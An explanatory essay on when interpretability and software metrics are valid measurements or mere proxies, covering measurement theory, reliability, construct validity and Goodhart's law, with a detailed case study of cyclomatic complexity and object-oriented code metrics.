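# When an interpretability score is a valid measurement and when it is only a proxy

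## What separates a measurement from a proxy

An interpretability metric is a rule for scoring how well people can understand an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or how well an explanation accounts for what the model does. Most current models are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers, called weights, set by an automatic training process. A person can learn almost nothing about why a model gave a particular answer by reading its weights. Researchers have therefore built many tools to explain models, and many metrics to grade the explanations and the models. Other metrics grade companies on how much they disclose.

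An interpretability score is usually easier to compute than to interpret, and other fields faced this problem first. Software engineers adopted metrics such as cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a program, as stand-ins for how hard code is to work with. Psychologists faced the problem even earlier, because no instrument measures intelligence or anxiety directly, and much of the theory below comes from them. AI evaluation in general now has the same problem. *Exposure is not manifestation* (2026), a paper on what detection scores denote, cites a survey of 445 language-model benchmarks which found that common choices of phenomena, tasks and scoring rules undermine the claims people make from the results.

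A *score* is the number a metric gives on one occasion. A *construct* is a property that the metric is supposed to measure but that nobody can observe directly. Researchers infer it from things they can observe, using what *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) calls a measurement model. This model is a set of assumptions about how the construct relates to the observations, and those assumptions may be wrong. A *proxy* is a measured quantity that people use in place of a construct because they think the two vary together.

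### Four constructs with overlapping names

*Interpretability* is how well people can understand the way a model turns inputs into outputs. *Transparency* is how much outsiders can see of a model or the company behind it, including weights, training data, test results and policies. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to its reader. Writers often use these terms interchangeably. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) notes that the field has no universal consensus on metrics, and that many proposed requirements have different names but overlapping meanings.

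Simple cases show how the four differ. A company that publishes every weight of a huge network is very transparent, but the network remains just as hard to understand. A bank that keeps a five-line lending rule secret has an interpretable model but no transparency. A printout of every multiplication inside a network would be a perfectly faithful explanation that no human could follow.

*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) argues that one score cannot track both faithfulness and plausibility. Suppose an explanation is faithful to system A and convincing to its user. If system B, which reaches its decisions differently, replaces A and the explanation stays the same, the user will find it exactly as convincing because nothing they see has changed, but it will no longer describe the system.

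Interpretability also depends on who has to understand the explanation. Schuff and colleagues point out that a perfect explanation in Spanish is useless to someone who reads only English. Asking people whether they understand is not enough either. The same paper cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which users trusted one decision aid more and rated it as more helpful, but performed significantly better with the other. So anyone who offers an interpretability metric has to name a population and a task, and decide whether to measure people's sense that they understand or their ability to demonstrate it.

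### The representation condition

The strictest answer to what makes a number a measurement grew up around physics. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, illustrates it with rigid rods. Lay two rods side by side with their left ends together and see which right end sticks out further. That comparison orders the rods before anyone has assigned a number to them. A measure of length is then any assignment of numbers M that reproduces the order. With interpretability in place of length, the requirement, known as the *representation condition*, reads:

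A is at least as interpretable as B if and only if M(A) ≥ M(B).

The ordering of systems that a metric M is meant to reproduce has to come from observations made without using M. For instance, one might give people each system in turn and record how well they predict its outputs on new cases. Without some comparison of this kind, M can be checked only against its own scores.

The "if and only if" is a strict condition because any two numbers can be compared and their order has no cycles, so the same must be true of the observed order. Suppose three groups of users rank three systems from best to worst. The first group ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two of the three groups put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. No metric can reproduce that majority order, because M(A) > M(B) > M(C) > M(A) is impossible. The remedy is to measure something narrower,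 such as interpretability for one of the groups.

The lengths of rods can be added as well as ranked. If two rods laid end to end match a third, the third can be assigned the sum of their lengths. There is no obvious way to join two models so that their interpretabilities add up, but an additive scale doesn't always require physical addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes a result that Luce and Tukey published in 1964. If two attributes jointly affect a third in the right pattern, as temperature and pressure affect the volume of a gas, observations of order alone can justify an additive scale for each of the two. Reading more than a ranking into an interpretability score requires evidence of that kind.

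### What the numbers allow

The conclusions a number can support depend on its *scale type*. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing anything the measurement established.

| Scale | What the numbers carry | Permitted change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-to-one relabelling | Numbers on football shirts |
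| Ordinal | Order | Any strictly increasing function | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and size of differences | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | Length, mass |

A statement about scores is safe only if it stays true under every permitted change of scale. Sixty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as thirty, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 140 and 86. Likewise, "twice as interpretable" needs a ratio scale, and "this version improved as much as the last one did" needs an interval scale.

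On an ordinal scale, relabelling the levels can reverse a ranking based on averages. Suppose a standard grades systems on two requirements, using levels that indicate only order. System A reaches levels 1 and 4, and system B reaches level 2 on both, so A has the higher mean, 2.5 against 2. If level 2 is relabelled as 3 (and level 3, if the standard has one, as 3.5), the order of the levels stays the same, so the new labels are as legitimate as the old. A still averages 2.5, but B now averages 3 and ranks first, although neither system has changed. Under both labellings, A has both the worst grade and the best one, and somebody has to decide which of those matters more.

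Stevens knew that psychologists routinely averaged ordinal scores, and he did not want to outlaw it. He said the practice had a "pragmatic sanction" because it often led to fruitful results, though the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between levels are unequal. Hand reports that some critics rejected even that restriction, arguing that statistical procedures make assumptions about how numbers are distributed but none about where they came from. This is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it doesn't justify reading a higher average as a sign of a more interpretable system.

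### Reliability

Repeatability is easier to check than representation. Classical test theory writes an observed score X as a true score T plus a random error E that is unrelated to T. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true differences:

reliability = σ²(T) / σ²(X) = σ²(T) / (σ²(T) + σ²(E))

If the true scores (T) of a set of models have variance 9 and the error has variance 3, reliability is 9/12, or 0.75. Nobody observes T, so a standard way to estimate reliability is to score the same outputs of every model twice and correlate the two sets of scores. The errors in the two rounds are unrelated, so any correlation comes from T, and it equals the reliability if the error variance is the same in both rounds. *Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to metrics for machine-written text.

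Error in an interpretability score can come from randomness in the metric, the choice of test examples, or disagreement among human raters. For methods that look inside a network, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends rerunning the analysis with several random seeds (the starting points for a program's random choices) and reporting which findings hold across seeds and which do not.

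A metric's reliability depends on the set of things it scores. If the error variance stays at 3 but the models are nearly alike, so that the true variance is 1 instead of 9, reliability falls from 0.75 to 0.25. A metric that separates good models from terrible ones may therefore be useless for choosing between two close rivals. Adding test items raises reliability. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula, in which a test k times as long, made of equivalent items, has reliability kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the original reliability. Doubling the length lifts 0.6 to 0.75. Unreliability also limits how strongly a score can correlate with any other. Two scores with reliabilities of 0.49 and 0.81 cannot correlate above 0.63, the square root of their product, however closely the true scores agree.

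None of this shows what the number measures. A count of the lines in a program comes out the same every time, but *A Rigorous Framework for Software Measurement* points out that it measures the program's length, not its complexity. Agreement between graders doesn't show this either. Caban (2026) observes in *Measurement Without Validity* that when every grader works from the same distorted input, they are agreeing on the distortion.

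### Evidence that a score measures its construct

*Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of its intended construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* for cases where no single outcome can serve as the standard of correctness. They imagine a test meant to measure proneness to anxiety, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The correlation supports that interpretation, but the test might equally be measuring academic ambition.

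The anxiety test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. This is *convergent* evidence: different methods of measuring the same construct agree. The test hardly correlates with social class or vocational aims, although a test of ambition should correlate with both. This is *discriminant* evidence: the score is largely unrelated to things it is not supposed to measure. *Predictive* evidence shows that the score predicts outcomes the construct should affect. For an interpretability score, one such outcome might be how quickly engineers find a fault planted in the model.

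Discriminant evidence is easy to neglect because scales can pass other checks without it. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for a fake-review detector, used six questionnaire scales to measure six aspects of explanation quality. Each scale was internally consistent, with reliability coefficients between 0.71 and 0.88, and the convergent checks were acceptable to good. But the scales also correlated strongly with one another. For many pairs, the ratio of between-scale to within-scale correlations exceeded the recommended ceiling of 0.85 to 0.90. Participants may have reported one overall impression six times, so the paper treats differences on particular scales as provisional.

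*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) names two main problems that can undermine a score, *construct underrepresentation* and *construct-irrelevant variance*. Construct underrepresentation means that the metric leaves out part of the construct. For example, a score for how well users predict a model's typical outputs would miss whether they can foresee its failures. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something other than the construct affects the score. It can lower scores, as when hard reading passages hurt poor readers on a test of subject knowledge, but it can also raise them. Peh and colleagues point out that on a test of how well people work with AI, a candidate can paste the task into the assistant, submit its reply and get marks for a skill they lack. Explanations of models can have a similar problem. Schuff and colleagues describe earlier work in which people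 looked at heat maps that shade each word of a text by its importance to the model, and word length distorted how they interpreted the shading.

The definition of the construct determines which influences on a score are irrelevant. In Messick's example, skill at communicating mathematical ideas contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader "mathematical power". Similarly, clear prose should raise an explanation's score for how easily people understand it, but not its score for faithfulness.

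### Rival accounts of validity

Theorists who accept all these kinds of evidence still disagree about what the evidence is for. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh (2003) show this disagreement in *Validity and Truth* by asking what would make the sentence "IQ-scores measure intelligence" true.

On the representational theory of measurement, an IQ score is not a valid measurement because it represents no observed order among people. The score is a total, and people with different patterns of right and wrong answers can get the same total. That would be harmless if everyone who passed a hard question also passed all the easier ones, but some people don't. The same objection applies to an interpretability or transparency score that adds up points for unlike items. A drawback of this standard is that it makes most psychological tests, perhaps all of them, invalid.

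Latent-variable modelling is less strict. It treats the construct as an unobserved variable that several observed indicators reflect. In the simplest version, expected scores rise with that variable and, once its value is fixed, don't vary systematically with anything else. If two models are equally interpretable but the larger one reliably scores higher, the indicator is biased. The assumption is useful because data can contradict its consequences. Its critics ask what the unobserved variable is. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that such models can be interpreted consistently only if the variable is real. Hand thinks the variable is defined by its relations to the indicators, much as "quality of life" is defined by the components of a quality-of-life scale.

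Messick held that validity belongs to how people interpret and use scores, not to the test itself, and he counted the consequences of that use as part of the evidence. The same score could then be valid for deciding which of two explanation methods deserves more study, but invalid for certifying a medical device. Borsboom and his co-authors think this view confuses whether an interpretation is true with how well it is supported. They say that calling an interpretation valid only means calling it true. *The Concept of Validity* (2004) instead defines a test as valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores.

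Messick's position is more useful to someone who has to act on a score, because they have only evidence to go on. But the causal definition leads to sharper experiments. A researcher can change how interpretable a system is, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the score moves. They can also run the metric on a *null model*, such as a network with random weights that has learned nothing, and see whether the score drops.

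Interpretability may not meet the requirement that the attribute exist. Jacobs and Wallach describe fairness as an essentially contested construct and argue that disputes over fairness metrics are really disputes over what fairness is. Interpretability seems similar because it depends on the reader and the purpose. If it is not a single attribute, a score may still measure something narrower, such as how well radiologists can predict one model's errors.

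The pragmatic view sets a weaker requirement than any of these, namely that a proxy is good enough if it predicts what one cares about. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, an employer doesn't care whether applicants can manipulate blocks, but will use a block test that predicts how well they work. A proxy can also become a measurement. People first trusted the mercury column because it roughly agreed with touch, then found that it gave more regular results than touch did. Once they also had a theory of heat that explained why, nobody would have used touch to correct a thermometer.

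The forum post *What Makes A Good Measurement Device?* uses the thermometer as a model for interpretability tools. It argues that training a network to imitate people's reports of how hot things feel would miss the discovery that made thermometers valuable, which is that a single number predicts which of two objects will warm the other. A commenter replied that when the construct exists in someone's head, people's reports may be the most valid measure of it. That reply works for plausibility but not for faithfulness, because faithfulness concerns the model's computation, and a reader's impression gives no access to that.

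Relying on prediction has a more general weakness. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) argues that when a trained model is used as a measuring instrument, more than one mapping from observations to numbers is possible, and predictive accuracy cannot determine what the instrument measures. Two instruments can predict equally well on the test data and still give different measurements on a new case.

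### When a proxy becomes a target

A proxy does little harm as long as people only observe it, apply it to the kinds of cases where somebody has checked it, and can tolerate occasional mistakes. Fever is a good sign of infection, but if a hospital paid its wards for low temperature readings, staff would soon find ways to lower the readings without treating infections. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 1996, Hand gave school league tables and the exercise that graded university departments on their research as British examples. He wrote that a proxy may be precise and statistically sound and still distort the objectives once somebody uses it for control.

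A score can be written as S = C + N, where C is the construct and N is everything else that moves the score. Among models that nobody built with the metric in mind, N may vary little, so S follows C closely. But the highest scorer out of a hundred is probably high on both C and N. If C and N are independent and normally distributed, its expected lead over the average on C is its lead on S multiplied by C's share of the variance in S. With a share of 0.75, a model four points above average on the score is about three points above average on the construct, so selecting on the score brings a real gain, but a smaller one than the gain in score.

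Training against the score is worse, because a developer can then change N directly. Suppose a week's work can raise either C by one point or N by three. Anyone whose reward depends on S will work on N, which raises the score by three points and leaves C unchanged. The earlier correlation doesn't reveal this problem, because it was measured when nobody was trying to raise N.

Schuff and colleagues found that automatic scores on a public leaderboard correlated poorly with human ratings, and became less informative the more often they were used. The leaderboard was for HotpotQA, a test in which systems answer a question and pick out the sentences that support the answer. It scores systems by their overlap with answers and sentences that human annotators marked as correct. The human ratings came from crowdworkers who judged the systems' output. They covered only ten systems on one leaderboard,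 and Schuff and colleagues call the evidence initial.

In the latent-variable account, the score depends only on the construct. When that holds, the only way to raise the score is to raise the construct, so optimising the score does no damage. A proxy that merely correlates with the construct can also be raised in other ways. *Gaming* means raising it in one of those ways, either on purpose or through selection and training that nobody meant as cheating. A metric that passed its checks while people only read it therefore needs new checks once somebody trains against it.

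## Cyclomatic complexity as a measure of code complexity

Programmers divide long programs into modules, such as functions or subroutines, so that they can test and repair each one separately. In the 1970s some companies kept modules manageable by limiting their length. IBM allowed 50 lines, and the engineering company TRW allowed two pages. McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, objected that length is a poor guide to how hard a module is to test. A 50-line program made of 25 IF statements in a row can have about 33.5 million paths from start to finish, because each IF doubles the number. McCabe proposed limiting the number of paths instead of the number of lines.

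*Cyclomatic complexity* counts only a basic set of paths through a program, which combine to give all the others. McCabe could not use the total number of paths because a loop can repeat any number of times, so a program may have infinitely many.

### How to calculate it

The calculation starts from a control-flow graph. Each node is a block of code that runs straight through, and each edge is a possible step from one block to the next. With e edges, n nodes and p separate graphs (one for each subroutine), the score is

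v = e − n + 2p.

The following short program reads a number, removes any minus sign, and then subtracts 10 until the result is 10 or less:

```
A   read x; if x < 0 then
B       x = -x
C   while x > 10
D       x = x - 10
E   print x
```

The program's graph has five nodes and six edges: A→B, A→C, B→C, C→D, D→C and C→E. The program has only one subroutine, so v = 6 − 5 + 2 = 3. This score is one more than the number of conditions in the program, which has two, x < 0 and x > 10.

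For any subroutine with a single exit, cyclomatic complexity is the number of two-way decisions plus one. Each block has one edge leaving it, except for two-way decisions, which have two, and the final block, which has none. With n blocks and d decisions, the number of edges is e = (n − 1) + d, so e − n + 2 = d + 1. Programmers can therefore count conditions instead of drawing the graph. McCabe counted each part of a compound condition separately, because "if P and Q" has the same effect as one IF inside another. He counted a choice among N cases as N − 1 conditions.

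The paths ACE, ABCE and ACDCE form a basis set for this program. An input of −15 takes the path ABCDCE, whose edges are those of ABCE plus those of ACDCE minus those of ACE. Any path that goes around the loop more times is also a combination of the same three.

McCabe wanted the score to guide how programmers test code and split it into modules. In testing, v is the minimum number of independent paths that programmers should try. If they have tried fewer, either they need to test more or some of the program's decisions could be removed. He reported a limit of 10 per module, which he called "reasonable, but not magical". Programmers who exceeded it had to split or rewrite the module, unless the excess came from a long list of independent cases.

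McCabe offered little evidence that the score tracks complexity. He printed control-flow graphs in order of increasing score so that readers could compare the order with their own intuitions. He also described 24 subroutines from a real-time graphics system, ten of which scored between 16 and 64. The ranking by score closely matched the project members' ranking by reliability. This comparison suits the representation condition because the members' ranking did not depend on the score. But the members had picked those subroutines for being troublesome, so we can't tell from the sample how often a sound subroutine gets a high score. McCabe also didn't check whether a ranking by length would have matched just as well.

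### Shepperd's critique

By the late 1980s, best-selling textbooks included cyclomatic complexity, although few people had tested it. In *A critique of cyclomatic complexity as a software metric*, Shepperd (1988) criticized both the theory behind it and the evidence for it.

One of Shepperd's objections is that every decision adds one to v, wherever it stands and whatever surrounds it. Code without decisions scores 1 at any length, and adding an ELSE branch to an IF doesn't change the score. Shepperd accepted that ignoring ELSE branches might not matter for testing, since the number of basic paths stays the same, but he considered it a serious gap if the score is meant to show how hard code is to understand. Teamscale's *McCabe's Cyclomatic Complexity and Why We Don't Use It*, a blog post from a maker of code-analysis software, compares two Java methods that both score 5. One uses four IF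 statements in a row to label a weight as light, medium or heavy. The other, despite its name, sumOfNonPrimes, adds up the odd prime numbers below a limit, using nested loops and a jump out of the inner one. Most developers would judge the complexity of the two methods very differently. Some later metrics, such as Cognitive Complexity, add a penalty for nesting.

Shepperd also objected that improving a program's structure often doesn't lower v. He cited an analysis of 26 style rules from a programming handbook by Kernighan and Plauger, in which only two always reduced v. Jumping into and out of loops makes code hard to follow but doesn't raise v, because v depends only on the number of decisions. McCabe had proposed a separate number, essential complexity, to measure that kind of disorder.

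Shepperd's most important theoretical objection concerned modules. Each subroutine contributes its decisions plus one, so moving code from a program P into i new subroutines keeps the decisions and adds i to the total:

v(P′) = v(P) + i

The total falls only if the split removes enough repeated decisions. A program that contains the same three-decision fragment in three places, and no other decisions, has nine decisions and scores 10. If the fragment moves into one subroutine that the main program calls three times, the subroutine scores 4 and the main program 1, for a total of 5. But if the repeated fragment contains no decisions, the same improvement raises the total from 1 to 2. Anyone trying to minimise total v would never move straight-line code into a subroutine, however often the program repeated it. This objection applies to adding up scores to compare whole programs, but not to McCabe's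 limit of 10, which is set for each module separately.

Early supporters of cyclomatic complexity relied heavily on intuition. McCabe wrote that he had designed the measure to "conform to our intuitive notion of complexity". Shepperd replied that if intuition is reliable, nobody needs the metric, and if it is unreliable, it can't validate the metric. This argument goes slightly too far, since intuition can be the starting point for a metric, as touch was for the thermometer. But supporters then had to show that cyclomatic complexity was more useful than intuition.

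Shepperd's table of empirical studies shows little sign that cyclomatic complexity (v) measures code complexity. The correlations of v with error rates, development time and programmers' ability to recall code varied erratically. The best result came from a study of 165 procedures in the UNIX operating system, where v correlated strongly with errors, but the study appears to have left out every procedure without errors. Another study found that errors per thousand lines fell as v rose. Critics disputed this way of adjusting for length because error density itself seems to depend on module size.

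The clearest pattern in the table was a strong correlation between v and lines of code, which outperformed v in over a third of the studies. Shepperd concluded that, for a large class of software, v is "no more than a proxy" for the line count McCabe had set out to replace.

Shepperd acknowledged that many of the studies were weak. Several used programs of under 300 lines, and skewed data inflated some correlations. Effects were also hard to detect because programmers of similar background differed widely in ability, by up to 25 to 1 on one estimate. These faults weaken the evidence both for and against cyclomatic complexity.

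### Is the score only a line count?

Despite the critique, *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) describes the metric as still the most widely used measure of code complexity. The best reply to the charge that it merely duplicates length is *Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC*, by Landman, Serebrenik and colleagues. They reviewed 33 earlier studies that related v to lines of code, using R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. Most of the studies of single subroutines reported an R² between 0.51 and 0.96. They then measured 17.6 million Java methods and 6.3 million C functions from open-source projects, and found an R² of only 0.40 for Java and 0.44 for C.

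Adding up scores probably explains some of the higher earlier figures. When Landman and colleagues summed v and length over all the subroutines in each file, R² rose to 0.73 for Java and 0.70 for C, because a file with many subroutines has a high total on both. In an extreme case they describe from 1984, researchers found no correlation between length and v across the modules of one system, then sorted the modules into five groups by length, averaged v within each group, and reported an R² of 0.94 across the five averages.

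The rank correlations between length and v are higher than the R² figures suggest, at 0.80 for Java and 0.83 for C. Much of this agreement comes from very small subroutines. Half of the Java methods have three lines or fewer, which leaves little room for decisions. Among the longest 1% of Java methods, those with 77 lines or more, the rank correlation drops to 0.33. Some drop is expected, because the lengths of these methods vary less in rank. But v also varies widely among methods of the same length, and a 100-line Java method can score anywhere from 1 to 40, leaving out rare exceptions. A limit on v matters most for long subroutines, since 97% of the Java methods and about 86% of the C functions already score below 10.

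Landman and colleagues conclude that v is not redundant and support using it alongside line counts. Their finding answers the strongest version of Shepperd's criticism, but it is weak evidence about complexity. It shows that v carries information that length does not, but not what that information is about. The number of vowels in a function's name would also correlate poorly with the function's length. Landman and colleagues stated their hypothesis only in terms of things they could count, so they didn't have to say what complexity is. They also accept that v is itself a size metric that counts only the code governing control flow.

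Even a very high correlation between v and line count would not have shown whether v measures complexity. If longer code really is more complex, v could track complexity and still be unnecessary, because a line count would work as well.

A more relevant test is whether v predicts faults or difficulty among subroutines of the same length. Researchers usually approximate this test by controlling for size statistically. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), a comparison of human-written and AI-generated code, found that correlations between structural metrics and defects were generally small after this adjustment.

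Recent tests with language models as the readers of code provide little more support for v. *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* (2026) found that the functions models misunderstood had only a slightly higher v on average, and the confidence intervals overlapped substantially. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) found that models did not consistently make more mistakes about a program's behaviour as v rose. Human readers might differ, so these results bear only indirectly on McCabe's idea.

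### Very high scores in the Linux kernel

If v measures complexity, programmers should struggle with functions that have very high scores. Jbara, Matan and Feitelson, in *High-MCC Functions in the Linux Kernel*, looked for such functions in the core of the Linux operating system. Software tools commonly warn programmers at scores of 10, 15 or 25. A version of the kernel from March 2011 contained 802 functions that scored 50 or more, and the highest score was 587.

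Most decisions in the 100 highest-scoring functions were IF statements or the cases of switch statements, which pick one action from a list. Loops were rare. Jbara and colleagues suggest that developers cope with these functions because each call runs only a small part of the function, so a reader can take the parts one at a time. Within this group, v had almost no correlation with average nesting depth. It correlated only weakly with length, at 0.34 or 0.40 depending on which lines the study counted. This fits the pattern Landman and colleagues found among long subroutines.

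Jbara and colleagues also asked eight participants in a Linux workshop, mostly advanced undergraduates, to rate the complexity of 92 high-scoring functions after paging through each for a minute. The ratings showed little correlation with v. Participants gave low ratings to functions that repeated one simple pattern, such as a long list converting numerical codes to messages. One function in the kernel repeats the same small IF 113 times. The functions that seemed hardest had tangled jumps, which v doesn't count, or odd formatting, such as line breaks in the middle of expressions.

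The survey was small, and participants had only a minute to study each function, which may run to hundreds of lines. They reported how complex the code seemed, but nobody tested whether they understood it. All 92 functions had high scores, so the result doesn't show whether a function scoring 100 is harder than one scoring 3. But it is evidence against treating v as a scale on which 200 means more complex than 100.

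### Different tools, different scores

McCabe's formula gives an exact score for a given graph, but tools differ in how they turn code into a graph. A Teamscale post gives the example of a Java function with a single IF whose condition joins three comparisons with "and". McCabe's rule counts three conditions, so the score should be 4, which is what GMetrics reports. The Eclipse Metrics plugin reports 2 because it counts the whole IF as one decision. SonarQube reports 5, which the post's author could not explain.

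The counting rule can change whether a particular function passes a complexity limit without changing the conclusion of a study of millions of functions. When Landman and colleagues stopped counting "and" and "or", scores changed for 1.3 million Java methods and 1.5 million C functions. In each language, more than 70,000 scores changed by over half, but the R² between scores and code length changed by no more than 0.01.

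Comparisons of tools have found that cyclomatic complexity scores can depend on the tool used. Zarić and Rakić, in *Software Metrics and Multi-lingual Code* (2024), ran several tools on small programs written almost identically in C and Java. The commercial tools averaged 1.56 in both languages. The open-source tools, which were different for each language, averaged 1.56 for C and 2.74 for Java. Even so, cyclomatic complexity varied less between tools than the other metrics they compared. Kochberger, Haindl and colleagues, in *Comparability of software metrics and estimating the strength of software protections*, compared 12 tools and found major differences in cyclomatic complexity, while line counts agreed best. They advise naming the tool as well as the metric when reporting a score.

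Tools also combine scores differently. *On the Lack of Consensus Among Technical Debt Detection Tools* (2021) found that one tool adds up the scores of a file's methods. Another bases its complexity figure for a file on dependencies between methods, which have little to do with McCabe's count. Bugs also cause variation. The tool that Jbara and colleagues used for Linux counted an arithmetic-style operator as a branch until they corrected for it.

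A reliability check that used only one tool would miss disagreements between tools, because each tool gives the same code the same score every time. Researchers can detect these disagreements only by treating the choice of tool as a source of error. A team that copies a limit of 10 from a project that uses a different tool may adopt a stricter or looser standard than it realises.

### Lower scores for the same logic

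Most complexity limits apply to single functions, so a programmer can meet them by moving decisions into other functions. The Shape of Code blog post *McCabe’s cyclomatic complexity and accounting fraud* starts with a main function containing four consecutive IF-ELSE statements, then moves each statement into its own function, leaving a main function that only calls the other four.

| | One function | Five functions |
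|---|---|---|
| Score of the main function | 5 | 1 |
| Highest score of any function | 5 | 2 |
| Total of all scores | 5 | 9 |
| Possible paths through the program | 16 | 16 |

The program still makes the same four decisions in the same order, but the total rises by four, as Shepperd's formula predicts, and the highest score falls by three. The edit therefore looks like an improvement to a manager who checks each function, while one who checks the total sees the code getting worse.

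Changes like this occur in real code. Jbara and colleagues describe a Linux function whose score fell from 154 to 3 between two versions. The developers had replaced its contents with calls to two new functions, one of which scored 154. In another function, part of the reduction came from replacing the logical "or" with a bitwise "or", an operator that works on binary digits and that the metric doesn't count. A third function dropped from 563 to 8 when a lookup table replaced a huge switch statement.

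The lookup table may well have made the code easier to maintain. Some splits also take insight. In one function called main, developers created 13 new functions and reorganised the error handling, which required them to understand the logic closely. A commenter on the Shape of Code post said that programmers can extract functions well or badly, and that the score doesn't distinguish between the two. Jbara and colleagues warn that dividing some long functions would be "artificial" and could make the code worse by separating things that belong together.

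Developers may have made the Linux changes for reasons unrelated to the metric. All of the changes would still help the code meet a limit on v, including the one that only moved the code. When a proxy becomes a target, an easy edit can raise compliance without making the program simpler.

### A count of paths and a claim about complexity

The name "cyclomatic complexity" combines a property of a graph with a claim about code. Once a team has fixed the rules for drawing the graph, v is a sound count of the independent paths through it, so a function with a score of 10 has twice as many as a function with a score of 5. The evidence does not support calling the first function twice as complex, and among functions with very high scores, it is doubtful whether a higher score even means more complex code.

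v is clearly useful in testing as a count of paths. In the example with four IF-ELSE statements, two tests can cover every branch, one with all the conditions true and one with all of them false. Covering every path would take 16 tests. McCabe's method requires five, which is more thorough than covering the branches but avoids testing every combination. Teamscale, which otherwise rejects the metric, accepts its use for estimating how much work it takes to write tests.

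Even here, the number of paths is not the same as the effort of testing them. McCabe noted that the data may make some paths impossible to run. Shepperd cites an argument by Humphreys that replacing a series of IF statements with a decision table lowers v substantially but leaves testers with the same boundary conditions to check, so testing takes about as much effort as before.

Teams may still find v useful as a rough proxy for problems in code. The commenter on the Shape of Code post reported that a weighted mix of line count and v found real problems with far fewer false alarms than either number alone. This is one programmer's experience, reported without figures, but a team can test such a score by checking whether the functions it flags need attention, without assuming that v measures complexity in general.

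## Object-oriented code metrics and the attempts to validate them

Object-oriented programmers organise code into *classes*. A class combines data, called attributes, with the functions that use it, called methods. A banking program might have an Account class with a balance and methods for deposits and withdrawals. A SavingsAccount class could *inherit* all of this and add interest. Cyclomatic complexity counts only the decisions inside each method, but much of the difficulty of understanding object-oriented code comes from the connections between classes, because a reader may have to follow one calculation through several of them.

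In the early 1990s Chidamber and Kemerer proposed six metrics for classes. El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-Oriented Metrics*, define them as follows.

| Metric | What it counts for a class | Intended property |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted methods per class (WMC) | Its methods, sometimes weighted by their cyclomatic complexity | Complexity |
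| Depth of inheritance tree (DIT) | Steps on the longest path up to the top of the inheritance hierarchy | Inheritance |
| Number of children (NOC) | Classes that inherit from it | Inheritance |
| Coupling between objects (CBO) | Other classes that it uses or that use it | Coupling |
| Response for a class (RFC) | Its methods, plus the methods they call directly | Coupling |
| Lack of cohesion in methods (LCOM) | Pairs of methods with no attributes in common, minus pairs with some (zero if negative) | Cohesion |

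*Coupling* is how much a class depends on others, and *cohesion* is how well its parts belong together. LCOM (lack of cohesion in methods) is the number of pairs of methods that share no attributes minus the number that share some, with negative results set to 0. A class with four methods has six pairs, so if four pairs share no attributes and two do, LCOM is 2. LCOM is 0 when three of the six pairs share attributes and also when all six do, so it can't distinguish these two levels of cohesion.

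The theory behind the suite is that a program's structure affects the mental burden on the people who work with it, and that a heavier burden leads to more faults. Experiments on inheritance give this theory mixed support. In one series that El Emam and colleagues review, programmers maintained a program with three levels of inheritance faster than one with none. With five levels they were slower, though not significantly. Other researchers ran similar experiments and concluded that the number of methods a programmer had to trace mattered, not the depth of inheritance.

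*Comments on "A metrics suite for object oriented design"* (1995) argued that it was premature to apply the suite while the rules for counting basic quantities, such as the number of methods in a class, were still ambiguous.

### Weyuker's properties

Researchers can check a metric's formula before they collect any data. Weyuker (1988), in *Evaluating software complexity measures*, proposed nine properties that a complexity metric should have if it works from a program's text. Write |P| for the score of program P, and P;Q for P followed by Q. Six of the properties are:

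- **Same job, different scores.** Some programs that do the same thing differ in complexity. A loop that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 100 gives the same answer as the formula 100 × 101 / 2.
- **Monotonicity.** Adding code never lowers the score, so |P| ≤ |P;Q| and |Q| ≤ |P;Q|.
- **Interaction.** Two programs with equal scores can have different scores once the same code R follows each. Suppose P and Q each set one variable, and R uses only the variable that P sets. A reader has to connect the two parts in P;R but not in Q;R.
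- **Order.** Rearranging the statements of a program can change its score, for instance by moving one loop inside another.
- **Renaming.** Changing the names of variables never changes the score.
- **More than the sum.** For some programs, |P| + |Q| < |P;Q|.

Weyuker tested four metrics, including statement count and cyclomatic complexity, and none had all nine properties. Cyclomatic complexity lacks the interaction and order properties because it depends only on the number of decisions. It also lacks the "more than the sum" property, since joining programs that score 3 and 4 gives a program that scores 6.

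The renaming property limits the kind of complexity the list can describe. Most people would find a program easier to follow if it called a variable `monthlyRent` instead of `x7`, so a metric with this property misses part of what makes code hard to read.

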